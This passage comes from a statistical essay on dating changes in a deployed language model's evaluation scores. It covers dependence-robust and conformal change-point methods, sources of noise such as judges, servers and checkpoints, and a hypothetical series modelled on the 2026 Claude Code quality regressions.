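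Self-normalisation cancels the long-run variance, σ_LR², so the analyst does not need to choose a bandwidth to estimate it. For each candidate run k, the analyst computes separate CUSUMs for the first k runs and the remaining runs, adds up the squares of all their values, and divides the squared CUSUM of the full series at k by this sum. The numerator and denominator are both proportional to σ_LR², so the distribution of their ratio under no change does not depend on it. At the true change point, neither shorter series contains the change, so the shift does not inflate the denominator. Aue and colleagues trace the approach to Shao and Zhang's 2010 work, which Zhang, Shao and two co-authors extended in 2011 to test for a change in correlated curves.

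Because self-normalisation cancels the long-run variance σ_LR², it is of limited use for locating the shift. The run with the largest ratio can serve as an estimated date, but the width of the interval around it is proportional to σ_LR²/δ², so an analyst who wants to give a margin in runs still has to make the variance estimate that self-normalisation was designed to avoid.

The block bootstrap approximates the effect of correlation by resampling. The analyst cuts the residuals into blocks of, say, ten consecutive runs, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them into an artificial series. Most of the short-range correlation survives because each block keeps its runs in their original order. Computing the CUSUM on many such series shows how large it becomes when nothing has changed. Sharipov, Tewes and Wendler used this approach in 2016 to calibrate a change-point test for data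 made up of curves, based on the norm of the CUSUM.

Cai and Zhou use a related bootstrap. They take the differences between the sums of neighbouring blocks and multiply each by a random normal number. The mean cancels in these differences except close to a change, so they do not have to remove the change first. They use the bootstrap only to decide whether a change has happened. For the interval around the date, they use the limiting distribution with an estimate of the long-run variance, which they allow to vary over time.

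In principle, blocks can also be used to estimate the margin of error for the shift's date. The analyst can add the estimated shift to each artificial series, estimate its date again, and use the spread of the errors as the margin. Aue and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap might shorten their intervals for short series or small changes, but they leave this for later work.

*ARC* (2026) tests a different use of blocks for location, in sets of plausible dates built by shuffling runs within the segments before and after each candidate date. The simulation used 250 autoregressive series of 120 runs, with φ = 0.5 and a shift of two standard deviations after run 60. With ordinary shuffling, which assumes independence, nominal 90 per cent sets based on the CUSUM contained the true date only 24 per cent of the time and averaged 2.2 runs in length. That coverage is much worse than the 64 per cent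 Bai's formula gives for a 90 per cent interval that ignores the same correlation. The shuffling test rejects a candidate if either segment looks uneven, and correlated noise makes segments look uneven even when the candidate is correct.

Shuffling blocks of ten runs instead raised the coverage to 86 per cent and the average length to 13.8 runs. The coverage is still below 90 per cent because shuffling breaks the correlation wherever two blocks meet, so sums over blocks of ten reproduce a factor of only 2.6 instead of 3. Longer blocks would preserve more of the correlation but leave fewer blocks to shuffle, and a segment of 60 runs contains only six blocks of ten.

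## Can the bound hold for the data in hand, and not only in the limit?

Intervals built from the long-run variance have exact coverage only in the limit of infinitely many runs, so their coverage for a record of 60 runs is unknown. Coverage can be guaranteed for 60 runs if the runs are independent. It can also be guaranteed if runs more than a known number of steps apart are independent, but the bound is then much looser.

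Suppose the pass rate falls from 80% to 76% after run 30 of 60, and half of each run's noise carries over to the next. With the true fall of 4 points, the limiting interval has a margin of ±16.5 runs. But the team has to estimate the fall from two averages of 30 runs each, and the difference between those averages has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. The estimate could easily be 2.7 or 5.3 points instead of 4. The margin is inversely proportional to the square of the fall, so the team would report ±36 or ±9 runs, even if it knew the long-run variance exactly.

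The team also has to choose between two limits, one for a change of fixed size and one for a change that shrinks as the series grows. Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation and Inference for Change Points in Functional Regression Time Series*, study series of paired curves and numbers in which the relation between curve and number changes. They derive the limiting distribution of the location error under serial dependence in both cases. But they build intervals only for a shrinking change, because the limit for a fixed change again depends on the unknown distribution of the noise. They know of few theoretical studies that build intervals for a fixed change in dependent data. The team therefore has to treat its four-point fall as a shrinking change, and the limit theorem doesn't establish how good that approximation is at n = 60.

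### Testing each date by shuffling

Hore and Ramdas's method, CONCH (conformal changepoint localization), needs neither limit. It tests each candidate date t by separately shuffling the runs up to t and the runs after t.

The analyst chooses a score T_t that measures how plausible t is as the change point, and computes it for the real order and for every shuffle. The p-value is

p_t = (number of shuffles whose score is at most the observed T_t) / (number of shuffles).

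The confidence set at level 1 − α contains every date with p_t > α.

The series of eight scores used earlier (83, 80, 84, 81, 77, 74, 78, 75) is short enough to work through by hand. Let T_t be the height of the CUSUM at t minus the height of its peak, so T_6 = 5 − 12 = −7. Shuffling the scores within runs 1–6 and within runs 7–8 leaves the CUSUM at run 6 unchanged, so T_6 is −7 or less after a shuffle only if the new peak is at least 12. This requires the four above-average scores in the first six runs to come before the two below-average ones, which happens in one shuffle in 15. The same calculation works for the other dates.

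| Candidate date t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM at t | 4 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| p_t | 1/35 | 1/15 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/15 | 1/35 |

The 95 per cent set is runs 2 to 6, and the 90 per cent set is runs 3 to 5. With this score, the set always contains the CUSUM estimate, because no shuffle can score above zero.

If t is the true change point and the runs on each side are exchangeable, the real order is no more likely than any of its shuffles. The observed score therefore falls among the lowest 5 per cent with probability at most 5 per cent. The set misses the true date only if the test at that date rejects it, so the analyst doesn't have to correct for testing many dates. This guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the series, the size of the change or the distribution of the noise. Ties between scores can push the coverage above 95 per cent,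 and breaking them at random makes it exactly 95 per cent.

Sixty runs can be shuffled in far too many ways to list. Hore and Ramdas draw a few hundred shuffles at random and count the real order as one more, which preserves the guarantee.

### How long the sets are

Any score gives a valid set, but a bad score makes the set useless. For example, the difference between the averages before and after t doesn't change when the runs on each side are shuffled, so every p-value is 1 and the set contains every date. Hore and Ramdas show that the best score is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are with a change at t and with a change at the true date. Since the true date is unknown, they substitute an estimate. For normal noise and known means of 82 and 76, the resulting score gives the same p-values as the CUSUM score in the example.

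In a simulation of 1,000 normal observations, the mean rose by two standard deviations after observation 400. With likelihood-ratio scores, the 95 per cent confidence set for the change point contained only 397, 398 and 400. A score based on weighted averages gave 385 to 408, and an earlier distribution-free method by Dandapanthula and Ramdas gave 362 to 432.

A test on text is closer to what an evaluation team would face. It used 1,000 film reviews, arranged so that the share of positive ones fell from 60% to 40% after review 400, and a score built from the outputs of a small language model trained to classify sentiment. The 95% confidence set ran from review 326 to review 463. If the model had classified every review correctly, σ²/δ² would be 0.24/0.04, or 6, and the limiting margin would be ±66 reviews. In this series, at least, the set with the finite-sample guarantee was only slightly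 longer than the limiting interval.

Hore and Ramdas also prove that every method with the same distribution-free guarantee is equivalent to CONCH with some choice of score, so a shorter set requires a better score or stronger assumptions. The guarantee assumes that there was exactly one change and, as usual, that the record's length was fixed in advance.

### Dependence that ends after m runs

A series is m-dependent if runs more than m steps apart are independent, as would happen if, say, the provider cached some answers for five days and then generated new ones. Hore and Ramdas thin such a series before shuffling it. To test date t, they keep runs t, t − (m+1), t − 2(m+1) and so on before the change, and t + 1, t + 1 + (m+1) and so on after it. Within each side, the kept runs are independent of one another, so the guarantee holds again if the series is stationary on each side of the change.

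With 120 runs and m = 5, the test of date 60 uses runs 6, 12, …, 60 and runs 61, 67, …, 115, which is only 20 of the 120.

Thinning loses precision even when the data contain no noise. Suppose the score is exactly 80% through run 60 and exactly 76% afterwards. With all 120 runs, the test of date 61 has one misplaced run among the 61 before the candidate date. That run comes last in one shuffle out of 61, so p is 0.016 and the 95% set contains only the true date. After thinning, the test of any date from 61 to 66 has one misplaced run among 11, so p can't be below 1/11, or 0.09. The same is true of dates 54 to 59, so the 95% set runs from 54 to 66.

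Noise makes the set much longer. If the fall is 1.4 times the noise in a single run, as before, the limiting margin is ±5.5 kept runs, or roughly ±33 original runs. The long-run variance of m-dependent noise is at most m + 1 times the variance of a single run, so thinning widens the margin as much as the strongest dependence that m allows, even when the dependence is mild. If the long-run variance were only 1.5 times the single-run variance, an interval based on it would have a margin of ±8.3 runs, but without the finite-sample guarantee.

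The theorem also assumes that the runs before the change are independent of those after it, and evaluation data may well violate this. A judge model's strictness carries over from one run to the next, even when the evaluated model changes between them, and the test keeps the neighbouring runs t and t + 1. A team could start the later side at t + 6 instead, so that all the kept runs are at least six apart. But then the tests of dates 55 to 59 would contain no misplaced runs, and the team couldn't rule those dates out with any amount of data.

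An autoregression isn't m-dependent for any m, because its correlations never reach zero. Hore and Ramdas tried the method anyway on 500 observations with a carry-over of one half and a change at 200. They kept every fourth observation, which reduces the correlation between successive kept observations to about 0.06. The sets lay between 160 and 220 with one score and between 180 and 220 with another. This is a single illustration, so it shows how long the sets can be but not how often they contain the true date.

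Hore and Ramdas write that exact validity in finite samples is generally out of reach beyond m-dependence, and that the analyst must settle for approximate or asymptotic guarantees. This is unsurprising, because if dependence can last indefinitely, a long spell of strict judging can produce the same scores as a worse model. Even for m-dependent series, the guarantee requires the analyst to know m, and an m estimated from the data may be too small.

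### Series with many measurements per run

Two papers from 2026 study dependent series in which each run gives many measurements, such as the average score in each of several hundred categories. Their results describe how the error scales with the strength of dependence and the number of measurements per run, p, which may exceed the number of runs. These results are rates, so they don't give a margin for 60 runs.

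In *Localizing Mean Shifts in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressive Models*, Sun, Karmakar and Michailidis (2026) assume that each run's noise is a linear function of the noise in the last few runs plus a fresh normal term. The linear function must be the same before and after the change. They measure dependence by γ_p, the sum of a shock's largest possible effects on its own run and each later run. For a single score with carry-over φ, γ_p is 1 + φ + φ² + …, or 1/(1−φ).

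With the fresh noise held fixed, the error of their first estimate is O_P(γ_p²/‖δ‖²) runs. For a single score, γ_p² is 4 when φ = 0.5 and 25 when φ = 0.8, the same factors by which the long-run variance exceeds the variance of the fresh noise. The result also assumes that n‖δ‖²/(pγ_p²) tends to infinity, so for the same change, a series with φ = 0.8 must be about six times as long as one with φ = 0.5 to keep this ratio the same. The assumption sets no minimum for the ratio in an actual series.

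They then estimate the linear function, subtract the predictable part of each run, and locate the change again. This filtering removes γ_p² from the rate, but it also changes the size of the shift. For a single score, subtracting φ times the previous score leaves independent noise with variance (1−φ²)σ², and reduces the lasting shift from δ to (1−φ)δ. The ratio of noise variance to squared shift is then

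(1−φ²)σ² / ((1−φ)²δ²) = (1+φ)/(1−φ) × σ²/δ²,

which is the long-run variance divided by δ², exactly as without filtering. The rate improves only when the strongest dependence lies in directions other than the change. This could happen if a judge's strictness moved all the categories together while the model got better at some and worse at others.

Filtering helped in the simulations, and it helped more when the dependence was stronger. In one example with 500 runs, 400 measurements per run and a change at run 250, the first estimate was run 265 and the refined estimate was run 247.

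The theory offers less support for short series. The refined rate contains an extra term, b_n, for the error in estimating the linear function. Even with one score, one lag and one coefficient, the part of b_n that depends on the length of the series is about 5 at n = 60. The formula multiplies this part by γ_p² and by the square of a quantity containing a constant that the proof only requires to be "sufficiently large".

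*High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allows more kinds of dependence. The series can be m-dependent, or the influence of the past can fade at least as fast as K₁exp(−K₂r^ϰ) at a distance of r runs. The constants K₁, K₂ and ϰ must be positive and independent of p, but the theory doesn't give their values or a way to estimate them. The condition excludes slowly fading dependence. *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence* (Wang, Liu and Feng, 2025) likewise states that its condition excludes random walks and long memory.

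One of their estimators adds up the squared CUSUMs of all the measurements. Its error is at most of order √p/‖δ‖² + √n/‖δ‖ runs. For a fixed change, the second term grows with the length of the series, as does the rough estimate based on the total noise in the CUSUM. This growth probably comes from the method of proof rather than the estimator. But the result covers weaker changes, since it requires n‖δ‖² to be large compared with √p instead of p, which means 20 instead of 400 when each run has 400 measurements. The strength of the dependence doesn't appear in the rate because the unspecified constant absorbs it.

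They simulated series of 400 or 800 runs, with 250 or 500 measurements per run. The series contained no change, and their noise carried over for two runs. Two earlier tests that assume independence reported a change in every series. Their own tests, set at the 5 per cent level, reported one in 2.0 to 7.2 per cent of the series.

Wang and colleagues tested 119 monthly US economic series from 1960 to 2025 for a single change, and all six of their tests found one at the 5 per cent level. The methods that add up the measurements dated it to April 2022, while those that use the largest individual CUSUM dated it to June 2020. The data appear to contain several changes, which may explain the disagreement. Without constants, we can't tell from the rates whether the 22-month gap is larger than these methods' ordinary error.

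### No method can escape the scale σ²/δ²

Better methods can reduce the error only so far. Suppose a team knows that the change came either after run k or after run k + m, and knows both means and the noise variance. Only the m runs between the two dates help to decide. If the noise is independent and normal, even the best possible rule chooses the wrong date with probability

Φ(−√m|δ|/(2σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is close to one half whenever mδ²/σ² is small.

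For the fall from 80% to 76%, the best rule for choosing between two neighbouring dates is wrong 24% of the time. For a fall of one percentage point at 200 questions a day, σ²/δ² is 8, and the best rule for choosing between two dates eight days apart is wrong 31% of the time.

The same calculation limits how short a valid confidence set can be. For the one-point fall, a 95 per cent set with its stated coverage at both dates must include the wrong date, eight days from the true one, at least 57 per cent of the time. This applies to any valid method, including CONCH.

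It also gives a lower bound on the average error. For two dates about 6σ²/δ² runs apart, no method can have an average error below 0.66σ²/δ² runs at both, which is 5.3 days for the one-point fall. Least squares has an average error of about 24 days in a long series, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor of about 4.5 at both dates.

Kumar and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their regression problem. When n is large enough, the worst-case average error of any method is at least 1/(e²κ²), or about 0.14/κ², where κ measures the size of the change. Their estimator reaches the 1/κ² rate, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

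For a small change in autoregressive noise, the long-run variance replaces σ² in this argument, even if the team knows φ exactly, because filtering leaves the ratio of noise to shift unchanged. But when a change is large and abrupt, the first filtered run after it moves by the whole of δ instead of (1−φ)δ, and stands out against the smaller fresh noise. With φ = 0.8 and a fall of 1.4 standard deviations, the best rule chooses wrongly between two neighbouring dates only about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for independent noise.

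## Do evaluation series from deployed models meet the conditions?

Evaluation series probably meet the conditions when a team sends fixed prompts to a fixed model and grades the answers with a fixed judge. But the conditions concern the correlation between runs, which researchers do not appear to have published for any deployed model, even when they queried one every day for weeks. For most sources of dependence, we therefore have to reason about how long the effect lasts and check our reasoning against a few indirect measurements.

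How long an effect from outside the model lasts matters more than how large it is. An effect that is the same in every run cancels in the CUSUM. One that fades within a few runs raises the long-run variance and widens the margin of error. One that starts partway through the series and stays looks exactly like a change in the model, and no margin of error accounts for it.

### Reused prompts and paraphrases

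Most teams send the same prompts in every run, so all the scores share a constant dependence on those prompts. A set that happens to be hard lowers every score by the same amount.

Reusing prompts makes a change easier to date. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a score into prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs on the same questions contain only prediction noise. Wang warns that this makes them a poor guide to a model's general ability, but dating a change requires only the difference between earlier and later runs.

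Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly every time and each of the others correctly half the time, for a pass rate of 80%. With fresh questions in every run, the variance per answer is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Reusing the same questions lowers it to 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.10, which shrinks the margin for locating a four-point fall at 200 questions a run from ±5.5 runs to about ±3.4. But the team will then miss a change that affects only questions outside its set.

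Reused prompts would create a worse kind of dependence if the provider stored the answers and returned them again. With ordinary prompt caching, the provider stores the processed input but still generates a new response, as *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains.

Correlation between paraphrases of one question occurs within a run and doesn't link one run to the next. Kaplan found that it multiplied the variance of a comparison between two versions of a model by up to 3.0. The factor was largest where the versions differed most, and was 0.9, practically no effect, in a comparison that found no detectable difference. This makes sense because a change in the model tends to shift the answers to all six paraphrases of a question together, while an unchanged model answers each paraphrase with a fixed probability.

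The correlation therefore affects how confidently a team can generalise a change to other questions, but it should hardly affect the estimated date of the change if the prompts stay the same. If the team writes new questions for every run, the correlation does affect the date. With a factor of 3, 200 answers are then equivalent to 67 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±5.5 to ±16.5 runs.

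### How much noise comes from the judge?

Kaplan built his instrument to measure whether fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as seeking resources that its task doesn't require. He tested many versions of two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and had a larger model label the answers. Each version answered every question twice, so the true difference between its two sets of answers was zero and any measured difference was noise.

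Across 40 versions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on the resource-seeking questions. The average difference was 0.6 points because positive and negative differences largely cancelled. The 95 per cent intervals, which treat the question as the independent unit, excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Little of this noise came from the judge. When it rescored 600 replies, it gave 98.5% of them the same label. In six comparisons between versions, the judge accounted for 2 to 16% of the variability and the models' randomness for 73 to 96%. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision and that a better judge would barely help.

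In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) seems to find the opposite. Messing varied the judge, the prompt wording and the sampling temperature, and used a statistical model to divide the variance of the average score among them. One test used 141 answers that four language models had given to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

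Conventional standard errors leave out the variation from the choice of judge and wording. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, they were 53 to 70% too small. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around a single judge's result. Messing simulated samples of chatbot comparisons that AI judges had scored, and took the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. Conventional 95% intervals based on one judge and one wording covered that value reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

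Kaplan measured how consistent one judge's scores are across repeated runs, while Messing measured how much judges differ from one another. If a team keeps the same judge and wording throughout, the biases from both are constant and cancel in the CUSUM, so Messing's larger standard errors would usually overstate the uncertainty in the date of a change. But if the judge changes partway through, the disagreement that Messing measured becomes a step in the scores. A judge accessed through a provider's service can change without notice, just like the model it is grading. Using a saved copy of an open-weight judge prevents this.

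Neither study followed a judge over time. A judge's strictness could drift from day to day, as in the earlier examples, but nobody seems to have measured how strong the drift is or how fast it fades.

### Servers, traffic and memory

The same model can score differently on different machines. Kaplan's readings of an unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, but the evidence that the instances really differed is weak. In one comparison the later instance scored 2.8 points lower, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.6, but the gap fell to 0.3 points when he excluded replies that took no position. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues, who found that computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy, even with sampling randomness turned off.

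The effect of such differences depends on how the provider assigns requests to machines. If every request goes to a random machine, the differences mostly average out within a run. If each run uses one machine, they add noise that is independent from run to run. If all the runs use one type of machine for two months and another type afterwards, they produce a lasting shift. Users would then be getting different behaviour, although the model's weights had not changed.

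Server demand could also produce daily or weekly cycles if providers switch to methods that use less computation at busy times. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for such cycles in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*. They gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no long-term drift, but attributed 20.3% of the variance of the ten-answer averages to cycles with six periods, ranging from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days.

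I think this overstates the evidence for cycles. Their figures imply that the averages had a variance of about 0.0069. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.0068 even without cycles. They also tested each frequency separately at the 5 per cent level. A series of this length, analysed with their method, has 88 frequencies, so about four would pass by chance. They found six, none of them at 24 hours.

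Even real cycles would have little effect on an estimated date. A daily cycle adds the same amount to every score if a team always tests at the same hour, though it could look like a change in the model if the team switches from testing at night to testing in the afternoon. A weekly cycle persists, but its highs and lows cancel every seven days, so its effect on the CUSUM doesn't accumulate. If scores fall by four points halfway through the series, a weekly cycle with an amplitude of 1.6 points, about what Tschisgale and Wulff report for the 7.3-day period, could move the CUSUM's peak by less than two runs.

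Memory carried between conversations is potentially the most persistent source of dependence, since a chatbot that saves notes about a user may consult them indefinitely. It is also the easiest to remove. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends separate single-turn calls that retain nothing from earlier cases. A team that scores real conversations instead of test prompts can't do this. Xie argues that treating interactions in real use as exchangeable is hard to justify, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed those answers back into later prompts. The argument is convincing, but Xie doesn't measure how strong the dependence is.

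*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest to the ideal design. It sends about a hundred fixed questions to most of its 16 models at 2 a.m. every day and checks the answers by exact matching. In the second half of August 2026, scores still moved enough from day to day to change the models' rankings. *GardenBench* reports no autocorrelations, and 15 runs would be too few to estimate one usefully, since the standard error would be about 0.26. Tschisgale and Wulff have published data from almost 700 runs, so anyone could calculate the autocorrelations for that one problem.

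### Spending a query budget

We can write the score on run i as the model's true mean, plus an effect shared by all the answers in that run, plus the average error of m separate answers. If the answers have variance s² and are otherwise independent, their average has variance s²/m, and since this error is new in every run, its long-run variance is also s²/m. Let ω² be the long-run variance of the shared effect. The typical error in the date is then

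(s²/m + ω²)/δ² runs.

Adding prompts reduces only the first part. Suppose the shared effect has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and is independent from run to run, so that ω is also 1.5 points. Even with unlimited prompts, the 95 per cent margin for a change halfway through the series can't fall below ±1.5 runs for a four-point drop, or ±25 runs for a one-point drop. The two parts are equal when m is s²/ω², which is about 710 prompts if s² is 0.16. Beyond that, doubling the number of prompts reduces the margin by at most a quarter.

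The formula also shows how often to test. If a team can afford Q answers a day and tests every Δ days, each run has QΔ answers. Multiplying the error in runs by Δ converts it to days:

(s²/Q + Δω²)/δ² days.

The first part no longer depends on the schedule, so only the shared effect matters when choosing a schedule. The table gives 95% margins for a fall from 80% to 76% halfway through a long series, with 200 answers a day and a shared effect of 1.5 points.

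| Schedule | Shared effect independent between runs | 80% of shared effect carries over each day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 answers twice a day | ±6 days | ±19 days |
| 200 answers every day | ±7 days | ±19 days |
| 1,400 answers once a week | ±16 days | ±22 days |

The weekly figures are rough because they are errors of only two or three runs, and the theory assumes the error spans many runs. If each run gets a new server at random, frequent testing helps because it averages over more servers. But if the shared effect changes slowly, as in the earlier example of a drifting judge, testing twice a day doesn't help and weekly testing loses little accuracy.

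How best to divide a run between different questions and repeats also depends on the aim. Messing tested ways to estimate a model's accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with a limited number of queries. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so asking the same question three times wasted most of the queries. When every run reuses the same questions to date a change, those differences cancel, and 200 answers give the same precision on average whether they come from 200 questions or from 100 questions asked twice. Using more questions is still safer, because they cover more of the behaviour that might change.

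### Training checkpoints

Developers also evaluate checkpoints, the copies of a model that they save during training. Because each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before, the scores may wander like a random walk instead of varying around a fixed average, as the scores of an unaltered deployed model do. This would violate even the weakest of the conditions on dependence described earlier.

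A CUSUM can then find a change where there was none. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold (1995), in *Spurious Break*, showed that the usual estimate of a break date is consistent under very general conditions, but not for series that behave like a random walk. For those series, it can place a break near the middle even when there is none. Bai (1998), in *A Note on Spurious Break*, proved this mathematically. Estimating the number of breaks doesn't help either, since Nunes, Newbold and Kuan (1996), in *Spurious number of breaks*, showed that a standard criterion for choosing that number finds far too many.

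The false change can be large. Suppose a score takes 100 random steps with a standard deviation of half a point each. The difference between the averages of the first and second halves then has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, even if no single step is unusual. This standard deviation grows with the square root of the series length.

It is less clear that benchmark scores wander like this, even if the weights do. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, at 35 points in its training. It tracked the weights of one layer, which moved less than they would in a free random walk. Over 20,000 to 30,000 training steps, they covered 65% of the distance expected of such a walk early in training and 30% late. After the first 4% of training, the model's error on tokens that Python's grammar largely determines was flat in 20 of 24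 series, even though the neurons responsible for those tokens kept changing. Some behaviour can therefore stay the same while the weights keep moving, though error on predictable Python tokens may well be steadier than scores on a difficult benchmark.

Published benchmark scores don't settle whether the noise in an evaluation series is independent. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on a science exam had a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 points would typically produce that range, but so would a random walk with steps of about 0.2 points. They summarise the variation as a standard deviation, which does not distinguish the two.

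*MaP* (2025) describes sharp drops and surges in scores even late in training, which suggests considerable noise in addition to any drift. Merging four to eight neighbouring checkpoints into one model made the scores much steadier. An analyst who does this should use groups that don't overlap, because shared checkpoints would themselves make neighbouring scores correlated.

One solution is to include the wandering in the model. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, 2020) describes DeCAFS, a method that models the mean as a random walk and the noise as an autoregression, and identifies jumps too abrupt to come from either. It detects abrupt changes in such data better than existing methods. But a jump still has to be large compared with the random walk's ordinary steps, and a longer series doesn't make a small jump easier to detect.

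### Checks on a real series

The most informative check is to run the whole evaluation repeatedly on a model that can't change, such as an open-weight model on the team's own server. The prompts, judge and schedule should match those used for the deployed model. The runs should span several weeks, because two samples from one session can't show an effect that differs between sessions.

The team can then compare the variance of the daily scores with s²/m, the variance expected from the answers alone. With 60 runs, the measured variance has a standard error of about 18%, so if the answers alone should give 0.0008, a measured variance above about 0.0011 is evidence of a shared effect. A lasting step in the frozen model's scores means the judge or some other part of the evaluation has changed. A frozen model on the team's own server does not reveal effects of the provider's servers, so a dated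 version of a model from the same provider is a useful second control, as long as the provider does not change it.

Subtracting the frozen model's score from the deployed model's score removes any effect that both share. It also adds the frozen model's sampling noise, so subtracting helps only if the long-run variance of the shared effect is larger than the variance of that noise, s²/m.

The team can estimate the autocorrelation in the deployed model's series after subtracting the average on each side of the suspected change from the runs on that side. With 60 runs the standard error is about 0.13, so an estimate of 0.1 is compatible with both independence and a true autocorrelation of 0.3, which would nearly double the margin. A low estimate is therefore only weak evidence that the ordinary formula is safe.

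The team can check for a random walk by calculating the average squared difference between scores one run apart, then two, then five, and so on. This average stays the same at every distance if the noise is independent, rises and then levels off if the dependence fades, and keeps growing in proportion to the distance if the scores follow a random walk. The calculation should use runs from only one side of the suspected change, because a shift also increases the differences between distant runs.

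The last check is to repeat the analysis with wider spacing between runs. If half of each run's noise carries over to the next, keeping every third run lowers the correlation between neighbours from 0.5 to 0.125. For the fall from 80% to 76%, a formula that assumes independence gives a margin of ±5.5 runs on the full series, where the correct margin is ±16.5. On the thinned series, it gives ±16.5 runs, counted in the original spacing, where the correct margin is about ±21. The thinned estimate is less precise, but its stated margin is much closer to the correct one. Wider spacing doesn't help if the noise is a random walk, because it only makes the steps between the remaining runs larger.

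## What if behaviour changes several times, gradually or only for some users?

The estimators described so far assume one abrupt change that affects every request. But several changes can overlap, as they did in the spring of 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes made the product worse, each for a different group of users and on a different schedule.

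On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the interface appear frozen. It reversed this on April 7 after users complained. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the product kept clearing it on every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Both changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short to the system prompt, which is the standing text that precedes a user's request. The instruction made those two models and the new Opus 4.7 worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

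None of this affected the API, the interface through which developers call the models directly, so a team that sent its test prompts through the API would have found no change. A team that tested Claude Code itself would still have missed the first change if it set the reasoning effort by hand, and the second if its test sessions never sat idle for an hour.

Anthropic learned of the problem from its users and began investigating in early March. At first it could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the symptoms varied widely with when people used the product and which features they relied on. The bug took more than a week to find, partly because an unrelated change to the display of the model's reasoning hid it in most command-line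 sessions. The system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

### What a one-change estimator would return

Anthropic did not publish a daily score, so the series below is hypothetical. Suppose a team scored Opus 4.6 in Claude Code on 200 fresh tasks a day from February 15 to April 30 (75 runs), and that each of the three changes lowered the score by 3 points while it was active.

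| Dates | Changes in force | Assumed mean score |
|---|---|---|
| February 15 – March 3 | none | 80 |
| March 4 – 25 | lower effort | 77 |
| March 26 – April 6 | lower effort and bug | 74 |
| April 7 – 9 | bug | 77 |
| April 10 – 15 | none | 80 |
| April 16 – 19 | system prompt | 77 |
| April 20 – 30 | none | 80 |

If the team analyses the series on April 6, after the score has dropped twice without recovering, it has strong evidence of a change. With a standard deviation of 2.8 points per run, the noise-free CUSUM peaks at 2.3 in units of σ√n, well above the 5 per cent threshold of 1.36. But the CUSUM falls only from 46 on March 3 to 40 on March 25, because the score between those dates is close to the overall average of 77.3. Noise typically moves the CUSUM by about 10 over those 22 runs, so the estimated date could be almost any day between the two changes.

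More data would not necessarily help. If the three levels lasted equally long, the middle level would equal the overall average, and the noise-free CUSUM would be flat between the changes however long the series was. Cai and Zhou warn that the plain CUSUM may be inconsistent for this reason, and use the weighted version, which is equivalent to least squares. In the example, the weighted CUSUM is 13.7 on March 3, about 12 midway, and 13.1 on March 25. It therefore peaks at each change, but the dip between the peaks is too shallow to detect through the noise in a series this short.

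By April 30 the team has 24 more runs, but the evidence is weaker because the recovery has pulled the overall average back up. The noise-free peak is down to 1.5. The CUSUM now has a peak of 36 on March 3, marking the start of the trouble, and a trough of −33 on April 9, the last run before the bug fix ended most of it. Since the estimator ignores the sign, it could return either date depending on the noise, and the odds are not far from even.

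The system prompt change is barely detectable. If it had been the only change in the 75 runs, the noise-free peak would be 0.4. The average of four runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a 3-point dip lasting four days is about 2.1 standard deviations. A search of every four-day window would often find a dip that large by chance.

### When only part of the traffic changes

Providers often release a change to a fraction of requests first. If a share p of the traffic is affected, and a team's prompts reach the old and new versions in the same proportions, the mean shifts by pδ instead of δ. The typical location error is then

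σ²/(pδ)² = (1/p²) × σ²/δ²

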